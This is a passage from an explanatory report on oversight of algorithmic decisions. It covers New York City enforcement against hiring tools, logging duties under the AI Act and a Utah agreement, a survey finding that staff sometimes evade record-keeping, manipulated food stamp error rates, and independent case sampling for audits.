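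Enforcement may now be getting tougher. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That forecast covers the department's work in general, and tougher enforcement on hiring tools will be evident only when employers start paying penalties for them.

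### When keeping records changes the work

All these checks depend on records. Cigna's records, for example, showed how little time its doctors spent on each denial. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to log every decision point.

People may behave differently once they know what the log contains. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Philip Agre's 1993 argument that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Whatever does not fit the tracked categories then tends to go unnoticed. If a log records how long a reviewer keeps a file open, she can appear to have reviewed it by leaving it open unread. But if she phones and learns that a claimant has been in hospital, the log may not record the call.

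Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some said staff had become more careful. But 23 reported that employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people making "mass changes" to data to meet their targets and reversing them after the audit. The survey shows that evasion happens, but it is a poor guide to how common evasion is, because the respondents came from an online recruitment site and most had no more than five years' experience.

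States first checked samples of their own food stamp cases for errors, and they could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones. In 2017 Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska agreed to pay the federal government a total of more than US$16 million to settle allegations that they had manipulated their error rates on a consultant's advice. Federal reviewers rechecked some of the cases, but the government still considered the data too unreliable to publish a national error rate for 2015 or 2016.

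An agency can have an outside body draw a sample of cases for review after the decisions are final, so that staff don't know in advance which files it will examine. The people who decide those cases again should have no stake in the result. Neither precaution helps if the file is incomplete, so reviewers sometimes need to call the claimant and ask what is missing.
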